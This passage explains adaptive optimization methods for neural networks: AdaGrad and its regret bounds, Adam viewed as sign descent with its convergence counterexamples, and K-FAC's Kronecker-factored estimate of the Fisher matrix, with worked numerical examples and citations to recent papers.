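If the step leaves the feasible set, the algorithm projects back onto it. Using the partial sum costs little. In any coordinate, the root grows in round t by g_t²/(s_t + s_{t−1}), which is at least g_t²/(2s_t). The terms g_t²/s_t therefore add up to at most twice the final root. With η = W∞/√2, Duchi and colleagues obtain

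regret ≤ √2 W∞ Σ s_i

This is only √2 times the bound for the best fixed learning rates chosen in hindsight.

They also derive the denominators by choosing positive numbers with a fixed sum, one per coordinate, to minimize the total of each coordinate's summed squares divided by its number. Suppose two coordinates have summed squares of 100 and 1, and the denominators must sum to 11. The optimal denominators are the square roots, 10 and 1, which give a total of 11. Equal denominators of 5.5 give about 18.4. Denominators proportional to the summed squares also give about 18.4, so adapting without the square root is no better than using equal denominators.

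### Three versions

Duchi and colleagues first define AdaGrad with a full matrix, A_t, the sum of the outer products g gᵀ of all gradients so far. The step is −ηA_t^(−1/2)g, so the preconditioner D is A_t^(−1/2). The diagonal version, which is what people usually mean by "AdaGrad", keeps only the diagonal of A_t. AdaGrad-Norm replaces the matrix with a single number, the sum of the squared gradient lengths. *SGD with Adaptive Preconditioning* (Kovalev, 2025) credits it to Streeter and McMahan. *A Unified Approach to Adaptive Regularization in Online and Stochastic Optimization* (2017) derives the full version from a minimization problem over matrices, and the diagonal version from the same problem restricted to diagonal matrices.

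| Version | What divides the gradient | Regret bound, constants dropped | Numbers stored for d parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | Square root of A_t | W₂ × trace of A_T^(1/2) | About d² |
| Diagonal | s_{t,i} in coordinate i | W∞ Σ s_i | d |
| AdaGrad-Norm | √(Σ‖g_t‖²) | W₂√(Σ‖g_t‖²) | 1 |

The bound for AdaGrad-Norm matches the one for SGD with the best fixed learning rate, up to a constant. The full-matrix version needs the most computation, but Cutkosky (2020) points out in *Adaptive Online Learning with Varying Norms* that its standard bound is never better than AdaGrad-Norm's. The full-matrix bound contains the trace of A_T^(1/2), which is the sum of the square roots of A_T's eigenvalues. The AdaGrad-Norm bound contains the square root of Σ‖g_t‖², which is the square root of the sum of those eigenvalues and is never larger. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 16, these are 3 + 4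 = 7 and √25 = 5.

Cutkosky suggests that the problem is the learning rate. The standard analysis sets η in proportion to W₂, while practitioners try several values and keep the best. For a game that starts at the origin, the bound with the best η becomes √(x*ᵀA_T^(1/2)x* · trace(A_T^(1/2))). This is small if the gradients lie mostly in a few directions and x* has only a small component along them. Cutkosky constructed a long sequence of gradients in d dimensions on which the tuned bound is smaller than AdaGrad-Norm's by a factor of about d^(1/8), or roughly 3 for d = 10,000. Changing the sequence to give every gradient a larger component along x* made AdaGrad-Norm's bound the smallest again.

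*Efficient Preconditioned Optimization Methods with Frequent Directions* (2026) notes that the full matrix has a clearer advantage over the diagonal version when gradients are dense but confined to a few directions. Suppose each of 10,000 gradients is plus or minus the vector of 100 ones, and the feasible set is a Euclidean ball of diameter 1. The bound is 10,000 for the diagonal version but 1,000 for both the full matrix and AdaGrad-Norm. Duchi and colleagues expected the full matrix to be usable only up to a few thousand dimensions, and Shampoo was later designed to approximate it with less computation.

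### Sparse and dense gradients

The diagonal bound can be much better or much worse than SGD's. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 100 coordinates, and coordinate i has a gradient of size 1 in a fraction 1/i² of the rounds and zero otherwise. Coordinate 1 then has a nonzero gradient in every round, coordinate 10 in 100 rounds and coordinate 100 in one. This is a case of the sparse-data example that appears in both Duchi et al. and McMahan and Streeter.

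Let the feasible set be a box with sides of length 1, so that W∞ = 1 and W₂ = √100 = 10. Each s_i is √(10,000/i²) = 100/i. Without constants, AdaGrad's bound is

100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

and SGD's is

10 × √(10,000 × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/10,000)) ≈ 1,279

Now suppose that every coordinate has a gradient of size 1 in every round and that the feasible set is a Euclidean ball of diameter 1, so W∞ = W₂ = 1. AdaGrad's bound is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and SGD's is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. The table includes the other two combinations.

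| Gradients | Feasible set | AdaGrad's bound | SGD's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Box | 519 | 1,279 |
| Sparse | Ball | 519 | 128 |
| Dense | Box | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dense | Ball | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The shape of the feasible set determines which bound is smaller, even when the gradients are sparse. The sum Σ s_i is between 1 and √d times √(Σ s_i²), and this ratio grows as the gradients are spread more evenly over the coordinates. On a box, W₂ is √d times W∞, so AdaGrad's bound is never worse than SGD's, but on a Euclidean ball it is never better. Jiang, Mhammedi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Matrix Online Learning through Smoothing with Guarantees for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, make the same comparison between diagonal AdaGrad and AdaGrad-Norm. With d = 100, the advantage can be up to tenfold in either direction.

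A box allows the best point to have large values in every coordinate at once, including those of rare features, while a ball limits the point's length. AdaGrad therefore has the better guarantee when the solution is dense and the gradients are concentrated in a few coordinates. *Online Linear Optimization with Many Hints* (2020) shows how to combine algorithms into one whose expected regret is within a constant factor of the smaller bound, so one need not know the geometry in advance.

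These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound does not prove that an algorithm does better. Duchi and colleagues also built a sequence of examples on which the actual losses differ. Each example contains a single feature, and a classifier with every weight equal to 1 labels all of them correctly. The loss for an example is one minus the classifier's margin on it, or zero if the margin is at least one. Suppose there are 100 features and only the first appears for 10,000 rounds, after which the others appear at random. By then, SGD with learning rate 1/√t has a rate below 0.01, so it needs at least 100 appearances to raise each new weight from 0 to 1. Its loss is about 50 on each new feature, or about 5,000 in total. AdaGrad corrects each weight the first time its feature appears, so its total loss on the new features is 99. SGD does badly here because the schedule 1/√t keeps lowering the learning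 rate even while the gradients are zero. AdaGrad-Norm would not lower its rate in those rounds, so part of the gap comes from adapting the rate to the gradients, not from giving each coordinate its own rate.

### What AdaGrad normalizes

All three versions divide by a root of summed squares, so they pass the scale test, apart from the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. This is why the learning rate in the regret bound, W∞/√2, depends only on the feasible set. Layerwise normalization passes a stronger version of the test, in which each layer's gradient is rescaled by its own constant. Diagonal AdaGrad passes the same version with coordinates in place of layers, but AdaGrad-Norm does not.

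AdaGrad-Norm can be written as a normalized step, as in Gratton and Toint (2026), in *A unified convergence theory for adaptive first-order methods in the nonconvex case*:

x_new = x − η × (‖g_t‖/√(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_t‖²)) × g_t/‖g_t‖

The last factor is the direction of normalized SGD, and the middle factor sets the length. If all gradients have the same length, the middle factor is exactly 1/√t, and AdaGrad-Norm is normalized SGD with learning rate η/√t. In general, AdaGrad-Norm divides each gradient by √t and by the root-mean-square length of all gradients so far. A gradient ten times as long as each of the hundred before it produces a step about seven times as long as usual. No step can be longer than η, because the denominator includes the current gradient.

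Dividing by the whole gradient history largely avoids the bias that comes from normalizing a single noisy gradient. In the earlier example with gradients of +10 and −1, AdaGrad-Norm's first step points the wrong way on average, like normalized SGD's. Its average step points the right way once the squares of the past gradients sum to more than about 18, which takes one large gradient or about eighteen small ones.

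AdaGrad-Norm and normalized SGD also behave differently near a minimum. If the loss is smooth and the gradients are exact, the gradients shrink as the algorithm converges, and the sum of their squares can level off. AdaGrad-Norm then acts like gradient descent with a constant learning rate, while normalized SGD keeps taking steps of length η. Kovalev notes that on convex losses, the same η, proportional to the distance to the minimizer, gives AdaGrad-Norm an error of order 1/T for smooth losses and 1/√T for nonsmooth losses or noisy gradients.

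Diagonal AdaGrad runs AdaGrad-Norm separately in each coordinate. If it kept only the latest gradient, each coordinate would move by η, opposite in sign to its gradient.

### A record of gradients

A_t divided by t is the second moment C, averaged over the points that the algorithm has visited. A_t does not measure curvature, because it grows with every nonzero gradient even when the losses are linear and their Hessians are zero. The regret proof replaces each loss with such a linear function. Duchi and colleagues loosely liken AdaGrad to second-order methods that approximate the Hessian, but they note that AdaGrad uses the root of its matrix.

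The earlier quadratic loss (100a² + b²)/2, which has curvatures of 100 and 1 everywhere, also shows the difference. At (1, 1) the gradient is (100, 1), so AdaGrad's first denominators happen to equal the curvatures, and a step with η = 1 lands on the minimum. If AdaGrad starts at (1, 10) instead, the gradient is (100, 10), and it divides the second component by 10 although the curvature there is still 1. Newton's method moves by 1 and 10 from this point, while AdaGrad moves by η in both coordinates. A_t also never shrinks, so one very large gradient lowers the learning rate for the rest of the run, even if the loss becomes flatter.

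### Recent analyses

Curvature can still enter the guarantees through assumptions about the loss. Kovalev gives one proof for both AdaGrad-Norm and diagonal AdaGrad on convex losses, with a separate smoothness constant for each coordinate. The bound for diagonal AdaGrad depends on the sum of these constants and on the largest distance in any coordinate between the starting point and x*. Kovalev also proves that Nesterov momentum, which speeds up gradient descent on smooth convex losses, speeds up diagonal AdaGrad too. Up to logarithms, it improves the part of the error due to smoothness from order 1/T to order 1/T², while the part due to noise remains of order 1/√T.

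Suppose that the 100 smoothness constants are 1/i² and every coordinate of x* is 1. The smoothness term in the bound for accelerated AdaGrad is then proportional to 1.6, compared with 100 in the best earlier bound for methods with a single adaptive learning rate. If one coordinate of x* is 1 and the rest are 0, the numbers are 1.6 and 1. As before, AdaGrad has the advantage only when the solution is dense and a few coordinates have much larger smoothness constants than the rest.

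For nonconvex losses, Gratton and Toint prove that all three versions converge to stationary points, without assuming that gradients are bounded or that the learning rate is small. With exact gradients, the average gradient length falls like 1/√T. With noise, they assume that its variance shrinks during training, except for a part tied to the size of the preconditioned gradient. If the variance falls like 1/t^α with α below 1, the average gradient length falls like T^(−α/2), up to a logarithmic factor. If the variance stays constant, their bound does not shrink. The rate is the same for all three versions, so it gives no reason to prefer separate learning rates for each coordinate. *Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Gradient Methods under Refined Smoothness and Noise Assumptions* (Jiang, Maladkar and Mokhtari, 2024) does prove that separate rates have an advantage over SGD on nonconvex losses,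 but it changes both the assumptions and the measure of progress.

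## Adam: sign descent with running averages

AdaGrad's denominators only grow, so its learning rates keep falling even when the gradients shrink. RMSProp, which Tieleman and Hinton presented in a 2012 lecture, replaces the sum of squared gradients with a running average that gradually forgets old ones:

v_new = β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²

x_new = x − η g/√v_new

The squares, roots and divisions apply to each coordinate separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added momentum and a correction for the first steps. Adam starts with m₀ = v₀ = 0 and at step t computes

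1. m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t
2. v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²
3. m̂_t = m_t/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂_t = v_t/(1 − β₂ᵗ)
4. x_{t+1} = x_t − η m̂_t/(√v̂_t + ε)

The decay rate β₁ corresponds to θ in the earlier momentum formula. Kingma and Ba suggest β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999, η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, so m averages about the last ten gradients and v about the last thousand squared gradients. Developers of large language models such as GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3 used β₂ = 0.95, which shortens the average in v to about twenty steps.

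Line 3 is the bias correction. Both averages start at zero, so after one step m₁ = 0.1g and v₁ = 0.001g². Without the correction, the ratio m/√v would have magnitude 3.2, and for RMSProp, which has no momentum, it would be 32. The corrected values are g and g², so Adam's first step moves every parameter by η. Kingma and Ba report that omitting the correction often made training diverge when β₂ was close to 1.

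As β₂ approaches 1, v̂ approaches the plain average of all squared gradients, and Adam with β₁ = 0 and learning rate η/√t becomes AdaGrad. With ε = 0, Adam's updates, like AdaGrad's, don't change if all the gradients in one coordinate are multiplied by the same positive number. The constant ε breaks this invariance only where gradients are tiny. Where √v̂ is far below ε, Adam behaves like SGD with momentum and learning rate η/ε.

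Each coordinate usually moves by η or less, but it can move farther. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a parameter whose gradient was zero until now moves by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times η. If gradients grow by 11 percent a step for many steps, the move approaches about 7.3η, which exceeds the upper limit of 3.2η that Kingma and Ba give and is the largest that the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality allows. That inequality gives a finite limit only if β₁ < √β₂, a condition that many convergence theorems also assume.

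### Sign descent

Setting β₁, β₂ and ε to zero leaves m = g and v = g². Each coordinate then moves by −η g_i/|g_i|, and Adam becomes sign descent:

x_new = x − η sign(g)

Eschenhagen, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Clarifying Shampoo* that sign descent takes the normalized steepest-descent step under the maximum norm. If no entry of t exceeds 1 in absolute value, then ⟨g, t⟩ = Σ g_i t_i is at most Σ|g_i|, with equality when every t_i equals sign(g_i).

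For the example matrix G = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], the sign step is

sign(G) = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

The matrix sign(G) has singular values 2 and 0, so it has rank one. G has a singular value of 1 along (1, −1), but the sign step does nothing in that direction. The sign step also depends on the choice of axes. In coordinates along (1, 1) and (1, −1), G becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Its sign, with zeros left at zero, is the identity, which scales both directions equally. The Frobenius-normalized step, by contrast, is the same in any rotated coordinates.

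*Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) shows when this dependence on axes matters. It compares the expected decrease in loss from one step of SGD and one step of sign descent, each with its best step size, on a noisy quadratic loss with Hessian Q. The bound for sign descent is proportional to the share of the total absolute value of Q's entries that lies on the diagonal. This share is 1 if the steep and flat directions line up with the coordinates, and averages about 1.57/d if they point in random directions. Unlike the sign-descent bound, SGD's formula multiplies the noise by the sum of the cubes of Q's eigenvalues, so a few steep directions greatly reduce SGD's expected decrease.

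In simulations with 100 parameters and very uneven curvature, sign descent clearly beat SGD when the curvature's axes lined up with the coordinate axes, and roughly tied with it after a random rotation. In 1988 measurements on small networks, the diagonal share was between 0.1 and 0.6, far above 1.57/d but well below 1.

### How noise shortens Adam's step

Balles and Hennig also separated Adam's step into a sign and a length. Ignoring ε and the bias correction,

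m/√v = sign(m) × |m|/√v = sign(m)/√(1 + (v − m²)/m²)

Suppose that m has settled at the mean μ of the gradient in some coordinate, and v at its second moment μ² + s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The second factor is then

1/√(1 + s²/μ²)

A coordinate without noise takes a full step of η, and the step shrinks as the noise s grows relative to the mean μ. With μ = 0.1 and s = 1, v is 1.01, so Adam moves the coordinate by 0.1η/√1.01, or about 0.1η. With the same mean and s = 0.1, it moves 0.71η. Multiplying μ and s by the same factor doesn't change the step, so a coordinate with μ = 100 and s = 1,000 also moves about 0.1η.

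Balles and Hennig justify this factor by finding the multiple γ of sign(g) that is closest, on average, to the true sign. If the noisy sign is right with probability ρ, the expected squared error is γ² − 2γ(2ρ − 1) + 1, which is smallest at γ = 2ρ − 1. For normally distributed noise with μ = 0.1 and s = 1, ρ is 0.54 and γ is 0.08, close to Adam's 0.1. The two formulas give similar values at every noise level.

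### What this reading leaves out

The argument only partly explains the square root in Adam, because it assumes that the update uses signs. The same criterion applied to the gradient itself gives γ = μ²/(μ² + s²), which is the square of Adam's factor and about 0.01 in the example. Adam also applies its factor to sign(m), not sign(g). With β₁ = 0.9, averaging reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.23, so sign(m) is right 67 percent of the time and the best factor for it is 0.34, more than three times Adam's.

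Other explanations of Adam also have difficulty accounting for the square root. Kingma and Ba describe v as an approximation to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and the root as a more conservative way of using it. Balles and Hennig object that an optimizer based on this approximation would divide by v itself. If the aim were instead to divide by the noise's standard deviation, the denominator would be √(v − m²), not √v. A simpler reason for the root is that Adam passes the scale test only with it.

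The idealized factor also leaves out the noise in m. In the example with μ = 0.1 and s = 1, m fluctuates enough that Adam's steps average about 0.2η in length and go the wrong way a third of the time. They still move the parameter a net 0.1η per step in the right direction.

Finally, v − m² responds to changes over time as well as to noise. Orvieto and Gower (2025), in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*, give an exact identity for the case where both averages use the same decay rate β:

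v − m² = β × (running average of (m_previous − g)²)

The right-hand side measures how far each new gradient is from the average of the earlier ones, whether because of noise or because the parameters have moved. If a noiseless gradient stays at 1 for a long time and then drops to 0.1, Adam with default settings moves that parameter by only about 0.11η fifty steps later, much as it would if the gradient were very noisy. The step size takes about 3,500 steps to return to 0.5η. With unequal decay rates, v − m² can also be negative, and Adam then takes steps longer than η.

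The damping factors may matter less than the signs. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shuffled the factors randomly among coordinates, and training hardly changed.

### A convex problem on which Adam fails

Sign descent moves the wrong way when many small gradients outvote a few large ones, as in the earlier example with gradients of +10 and −1. A long memory in v prevents this by dividing large and small gradients by nearly the same number. A short memory does not. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, turned this weakness into a counterexample to the convergence theorem in Kingma and Ba's paper. On the interval from −1 to 1, the losses repeat in the order

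Cx, −x, −x, with C > 2

The losses in each cycle sum to (C − 2)x, so the best point is x = −1. The example uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3 this gives β₂ = 0.1, and once v has settled into its cycle the steps are as follows.

| Gradient | √v | Adam's step | AMSGrad's step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 2.86 | −1.05η | −1.05η |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76η | +0.35η |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97η | +0.35η |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68η | −0.35η |

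Adam divides the large gradient by a large number, but its running average of squared gradients then decays quickly, so the two small gradients together move the iterate farther than the large one does. The iterate drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval. Lowering the learning rate in proportion to 1/√t slows the drift but does not reverse it.

Adam's original convergence proof fails at the step where the squared distances to the best point should cancel. In the AdaGrad argument, each round's squared distances are multiplied by a weight √v/η, so each term that remains after cancellation is a change in this weight times a squared distance. If the weight never falls, these terms add up to at most its final value times the largest squared distance. Adam's weight rises and falls with v, so the sum can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

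AMSGrad, Reddi and colleagues' repair, divides by the root of the largest v so far, so its denominators never shrink. In the example it moves the right way. They proved that its regret grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, on a bounded set with bounded gradients. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) found an error in that proof too, because it treated decay settings that change over time as if they were equal, and gave a corrected proof. As with AdaGrad, one huge gradient permanently lowers a learning rate in AMSGrad, and practitioners mostly kept using Adam.

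A large β₂ alone does not rule out failure. For any fixed β₁ < √β₂, Reddi and colleagues built a similar problem in which the slope is C once every C rounds and −1 otherwise. With the default settings and C = 100,000, the rare gradient pushes x left by about 32η in total. Then v decays back to about 1, and the small gradients push x right by about 85,000η before the next large one.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removed both the condition on the decay rates and the need for huge slopes. For every β₁ and β₂ below 1, the three-step cycle with C = 2 + δ sends Adam to the wrong end if δ is small enough, and randomly ordering the losses does not prevent this. The average regret tends to 2δ/3, which is very small on this problem when β₂ is close to 1. For the default settings, the paper's drift formula has the wrong sign only if δ is below about 0.00005, so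 the average regret is at most about 0.00004.

### Fixing the problem before the decay rates

In all of these counterexamples, the adversary sees β₁ and β₂ before choosing the losses. Practitioners work in the opposite order, since they have a dataset and then tune the optimizer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, analyze this case for a loss averaged over n mini-batches. They assume that each mini-batch loss is smooth and that

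Σ‖∇f_i(x)‖² ≤ D₁‖∇f(x)‖² + D₀

The noise in this theorem may grow with the gradient, whereas the earlier theorems assume bounded variance. Adam with learning rate η₀/√t provably converges to a neighborhood of the stationary points if β₁ < √β₂ and 1 − β₂ is at most of order (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵. The neighborhood shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. If D₀ = 0, so that all the mini-batch gradients vanish wherever the full gradient does, the smallest expected gradient length falls to zero like (log T)/√T.

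When v averages over many steps, the latest gradient barely changes it, so the average of g/√v is close to ∇f/√E[v] and the average step goes downhill. When v averages over only a few steps, each gradient strongly affects its own denominator, and the average step can go uphill. In one of the paper's examples, nine mini-batches out of ten have the loss −x²/2 and the tenth has 5x². The average loss is x²/20, which has its minimum at 0, but nine times out of ten a sign descent step moves x away from 0. Sign descent diverges on this problem, and so does Adam if both decay rates are small. Assuming bounded variance would exclude this example, because its gradient noise grows with the distance from 0.

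The theorem thus gives a β₂ that works for each problem, but its threshold is far from practical. With a hundred mini-batches, it requires 1 − β₂ of order 10⁻¹⁰ and hence a memory of about ten billion steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim the threshold is tight. The theorem's qualitative prediction that smaller batches need a larger β₂ agrees with experiments. In a tuning study they cite, the best β₂ for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 at batch size 64, 0.99 at 512 and 0.95 at 2,048.

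Other convergence proofs for Adam have different limitations. Some assume that gradients are bounded, which already rules out divergence. Others give bounds proportional to 1/ε, which is 10⁸ at the default ε.

### Rates and the number of parameters

For large networks, a bound's dependence on the number of parameters d can matter more than its exponent in T. Under L-smoothness and a separate variance bound for each coordinate, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the O(√d/T^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of RMSProp and Its Momentum Extension*, proved that for RMSProp

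average of ‖∇f‖₁ ≤ order of √d (Δ₀L)^(1/4) σ^(1/2)/T^(1/4)

up to logarithms and once T is large. Li, Dong and Lin (2025), in *On the O(√d/K^(1/4)) Convergence Rate of AdamW Measured by ℓ₁ Norm*, obtained the same rate for Adam and for AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

This bound has an extra factor of √d compared with the SGD bound, and it measures the gradient in the ℓ₁ norm instead of the Euclidean norm. If the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates, ‖∇f‖₁ is √d times the Euclidean norm, so the two √d factors cancel and the guarantee matches SGD's. If only one coordinate is nonzero, the two norms are equal, so the guarantee is √d times worse and it takes d² times as many steps to make up the difference. Li and Lin measured the ratio of the two norms while training a 101-layer image classifier and found that it stayed proportional to √d, which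 is the favorable case, though even there the theorem doesn't show an improvement over SGD.

The proofs of these rates also use unusual hyperparameters. Li and Lin set β₂ = 1 − 1/T, so that v averages over the whole run, and use a learning rate proportional to 1/√(dT). This makes RMSProp close to AdaGrad with a fixed initial denominator, so such a theorem gives little information about β₂ = 0.95.

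### Adam as an online learner of steps

Ahn, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Optimizer via Online Learning of Updates*, point out that most analyses of Adam prove rates that SGD also attains, so these analyses cannot explain why Adam's components are useful. The paper instead treats choosing the step Δ as an online learning problem. To first order, a step changes the loss by ⟨∇f, Δ⟩, so choosing steps with low regret against these linear losses also lowers f.

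Adam corresponds to a standard strategy for such games, Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. The player chooses the move that would have done best against the past losses, plus a penalty on long moves. For one coordinate, let M be the sum of past gradients with older ones discounted, and V the similarly discounted sum of their squares. Minimizing

MΔ + √V Δ²/(2η)

over Δ gives Δ = −ηM/√V, which is Adam's step up to a constant factor and the small corrections. Momentum is the player's summary of past losses, and the square root is the same penalty that AdaGrad's regret bound favors. Discounting suits a network whose gradients change as it trains, because old losses become poor guides to the next step. This accounts for the form of the update, but a lower regret in the game does not by itself show that Adam trains faster than a tuned SGD.

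### Sharper tails than SGD

Jin, Liang and Zou (2026), in *Why Adam Can Beat SGD*, prove a genuine separation under the standard assumptions of an L-smooth loss and noise of bounded variance. It concerns unlucky runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, Adam satisfies

average of ‖∇f‖² ≤ order of 1/√(δT)

up to logarithms. For any fixed learning rate, by contrast, there is a problem on which SGD's average is at least of order 1/(δ√T) with probability at least δ. Suppose one wants the same bound with a failure probability a hundred times smaller. Adam's guarantee then requires 100 times as many steps, while SGD's requires 10,000 times as many. The limit on SGD also holds for learning rates that follow a schedule fixed in advance.

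The proof tracks the sum of squared step lengths. In SGD this is η² Σ‖g‖², so one enormous gradient can dominate it. Adam divides each squared gradient by a total that already includes it, and for positive numbers a₀, a₁, …, a_T,

Σ a_t/(a₀ + a₁ + … + a_t) ≤ log(1 + (a₁ + … + a_T)/a₀)

No single term on the left exceeds 1, however large the gradient, so the sum has light tails even when the gradients do not. Jin and colleagues prove a bound that grows only as log⁶(1/δ) for gradients weighted by Adam's own denominators. Removing those weights introduces the factor 1/√δ.

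The theorem requires β₂ = 1 − 1/T and a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, where the constant of proportionality depends on the problem. For a fixed β₂, the bound contains a term that does not shrink as T grows. The theorem also holds with β₁ = 0, so the advantage comes from the denominator, not momentum.

The comparison is with plain SGD, which neither clips nor normalizes. Hübler and colleagues already proved a log(1/δ) guarantee for normalized SGD with mini-batches, which needs no separate learning rate for each coordinate. Their guarantee is for the average gradient length instead of its square.

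## K-FAC: a factored estimate of curvature

AdaGrad and Adam set their step sizes from past gradients, which need not reflect curvature. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, estimates the Fisher matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the common losses. Xu distinguishes K-FAC from methods that only rebalance or normalize gradients because it estimates curvature. Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015) as a computationally practical version of natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari introduced in 1998.

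### Measuring a step by its effect on predictions

Natural gradient descent is steepest descent with an unusual measure of distance. Most networks output a probability distribution, such as the probabilities of the possible labels for an image, and the same change in the parameters can alter that distribution a lot or hardly at all. Amari's method measures a step by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they assign. The divergence is zero for a step of length zero and never negative, so it has no first-order term. For a small step v,

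KL ≈ ½ vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher matrix. Steepest descent under the norm √(vᵀFv) moves by −ηF⁻¹g, so the preconditioner D is F⁻¹.

A model with one parameter θ that predicts "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) has a Fisher matrix equal to the single number p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so θ can move about five times as far at p = 0.99 for the same KL divergence. *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation* (2017) points out that the Euclidean length of a step depends on the units of the parameters, while the KL divergence does not.

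### Factoring the Fisher matrix of one layer

A layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W to get s = Wa. Let e be the derivative of one example's loss with respect to s, which is the error signal that reaches the layer. The gradient for that example is eaᵀ, so its entry for the weight in row i and column j is e_i a_j. The layer's Fisher matrix averages products of pairs of these entries over labels drawn from the model. K-FAC treats the errors and activations as independent, which splits each average in two:

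E[e_i e_k a_j a_l] ≈ E[e_i e_k] × E[a_j a_l]

Let S = E[eeᵀ] and A = E[aaᵀ]. The approximate Fisher matrix of the layer is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, a large matrix made of copies of S, each multiplied by one entry of A. Multiplying a step X by this matrix gives SXA, with X written in the shape of W. The natural gradient step solves SXA = G, where G is the layer's mini-batch gradient, and so K-FAC updates the layer by

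W_new = W − η S⁻¹ G A⁻¹

Suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs makes its predictions directly, and the loss is ½(r₁² + 4r₂²), where r₁ and r₂ are the prediction errors. Let the inputs have A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and let W exceed the best weights by the identity matrix. Then S = [[1, 0], [0, 4]], because an error in the second output costs four times as much, and the gradient is

G = [[2, 1], [4, 8]]

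Multiplying by S⁻¹ on the left gives [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and multiplying this by A⁻¹ on the right gives the identity. With η = 1, K-FAC reaches the best weights in one step. A normalized gradient step would point along G, which is the true displacement distorted by the correlation between the inputs and the unequal weighting of the outputs in the loss.

K-FAC is exact here because, with this loss, the errors computed from sampled labels are independent of the inputs, which is not true in general. Consider a model with a single weight w = 1 that predicts "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wa)), where the inputs a = 1 and a = 3 are equally common. Larger inputs make the model more confident, so the sampled errors are smaller on average. The exact Fisher value is 0.30 and K-FAC's estimate is 0.60, so its steps would be half as long as they should be. Martens and Grosse say the approximation is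 unlikely to be exact in any realistic network, but they found that it captured the coarse structure of the Fisher matrix in a small digit classifier.

The factors take far less memory than the exact matrix. The last layer in the table belongs to AlexNet, an image classifier.

| Inputs × outputs | Weights | Entries in the layer's exact Fisher matrix | Entries in A and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
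| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion | 2 million |
| 9,216 × 4,096 | 38 million | 1.4 quadrillion | 102 million |

For the AlexNet layer, A was still too large to invert regularly, so *Distributed Second-Order Optimization using Kronecker-Factored Approximations* (Ba, Grosse and Martens, 2017) split it into two smaller factors.

K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. Martens and Grosse justify this by showing that, in their example network, the large entries of the inverse Fisher matrix mostly linked weights in the same layer or in neighboring layers. To estimate S, they draw labels from the model and run one extra backward pass. They keep running averages of A and S with a decay rate of up to 0.95, so the estimates cover many mini-batches.

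### Larger errors give longer steps

If W is moved ten times as far from the best weights in the two-output example, G becomes ten times larger, while A and S stay the same because neither depends on the true labels. The K-FAC step is therefore ten times longer, and with η = 1 it still lands on the minimum. The basic method is not normalized, since its step length depends on the distance to the minimum.

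Computing S from the true labels reverses the outcome, because it replaces the Fisher matrix with the second moment C, the "empirical Fisher". A tenfold increase in the errors then makes the step ten times shorter, as in the scale test for C⁻¹. For example, for one weight at distance r from its best value, with loss r²/2, the Fisher value is 1 and the empirical Fisher value is r².

| Distance r from the minimum | Natural gradient step | Step with the empirical Fisher |
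|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Raising the factors to the power −½ instead of −1 restores the balance. *Beyond SGD, Without SVD* (2026), which applies K-FAC to small adapter matrices added to a trained network, finds that rescaling the gradients then has almost no effect on the update if the method keeps no running averages. Clipping the gradients was still crucial for stable training, and the paper suggests that clipping protects the estimates of A and S from outliers.

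Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, judged the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a curvature matrix than the Fisher itself, and Martens and Grosse warned against it in 2015. But the empirical Fisher uses the training labels, which avoids an extra backward pass, and Kunstner and colleagues found that outside programmers had reimplemented K-FAC this way. They also examined two common arguments for doing so.

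The empirical Fisher fits the formal definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if the probability of the correct label counts as the network's output and −log of that probability as the penalty. This is one defense of it, but this choice of output and penalty also treats the map from the network's scores to the probability as linear, and the usual bound on the distance to the Hessian no longer applies. Fitting the definition guarantees little by itself, because the Hessian also fits it if the whole loss counts as the penalty.

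The other defense is that the two matrices approach each other at a good minimum. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this requires strong assumptions, including that the model's predicted probabilities match the true distribution of labels. Even then, the argument applies only near the minimum, not to the steps the optimizer takes to get there.

### Damping

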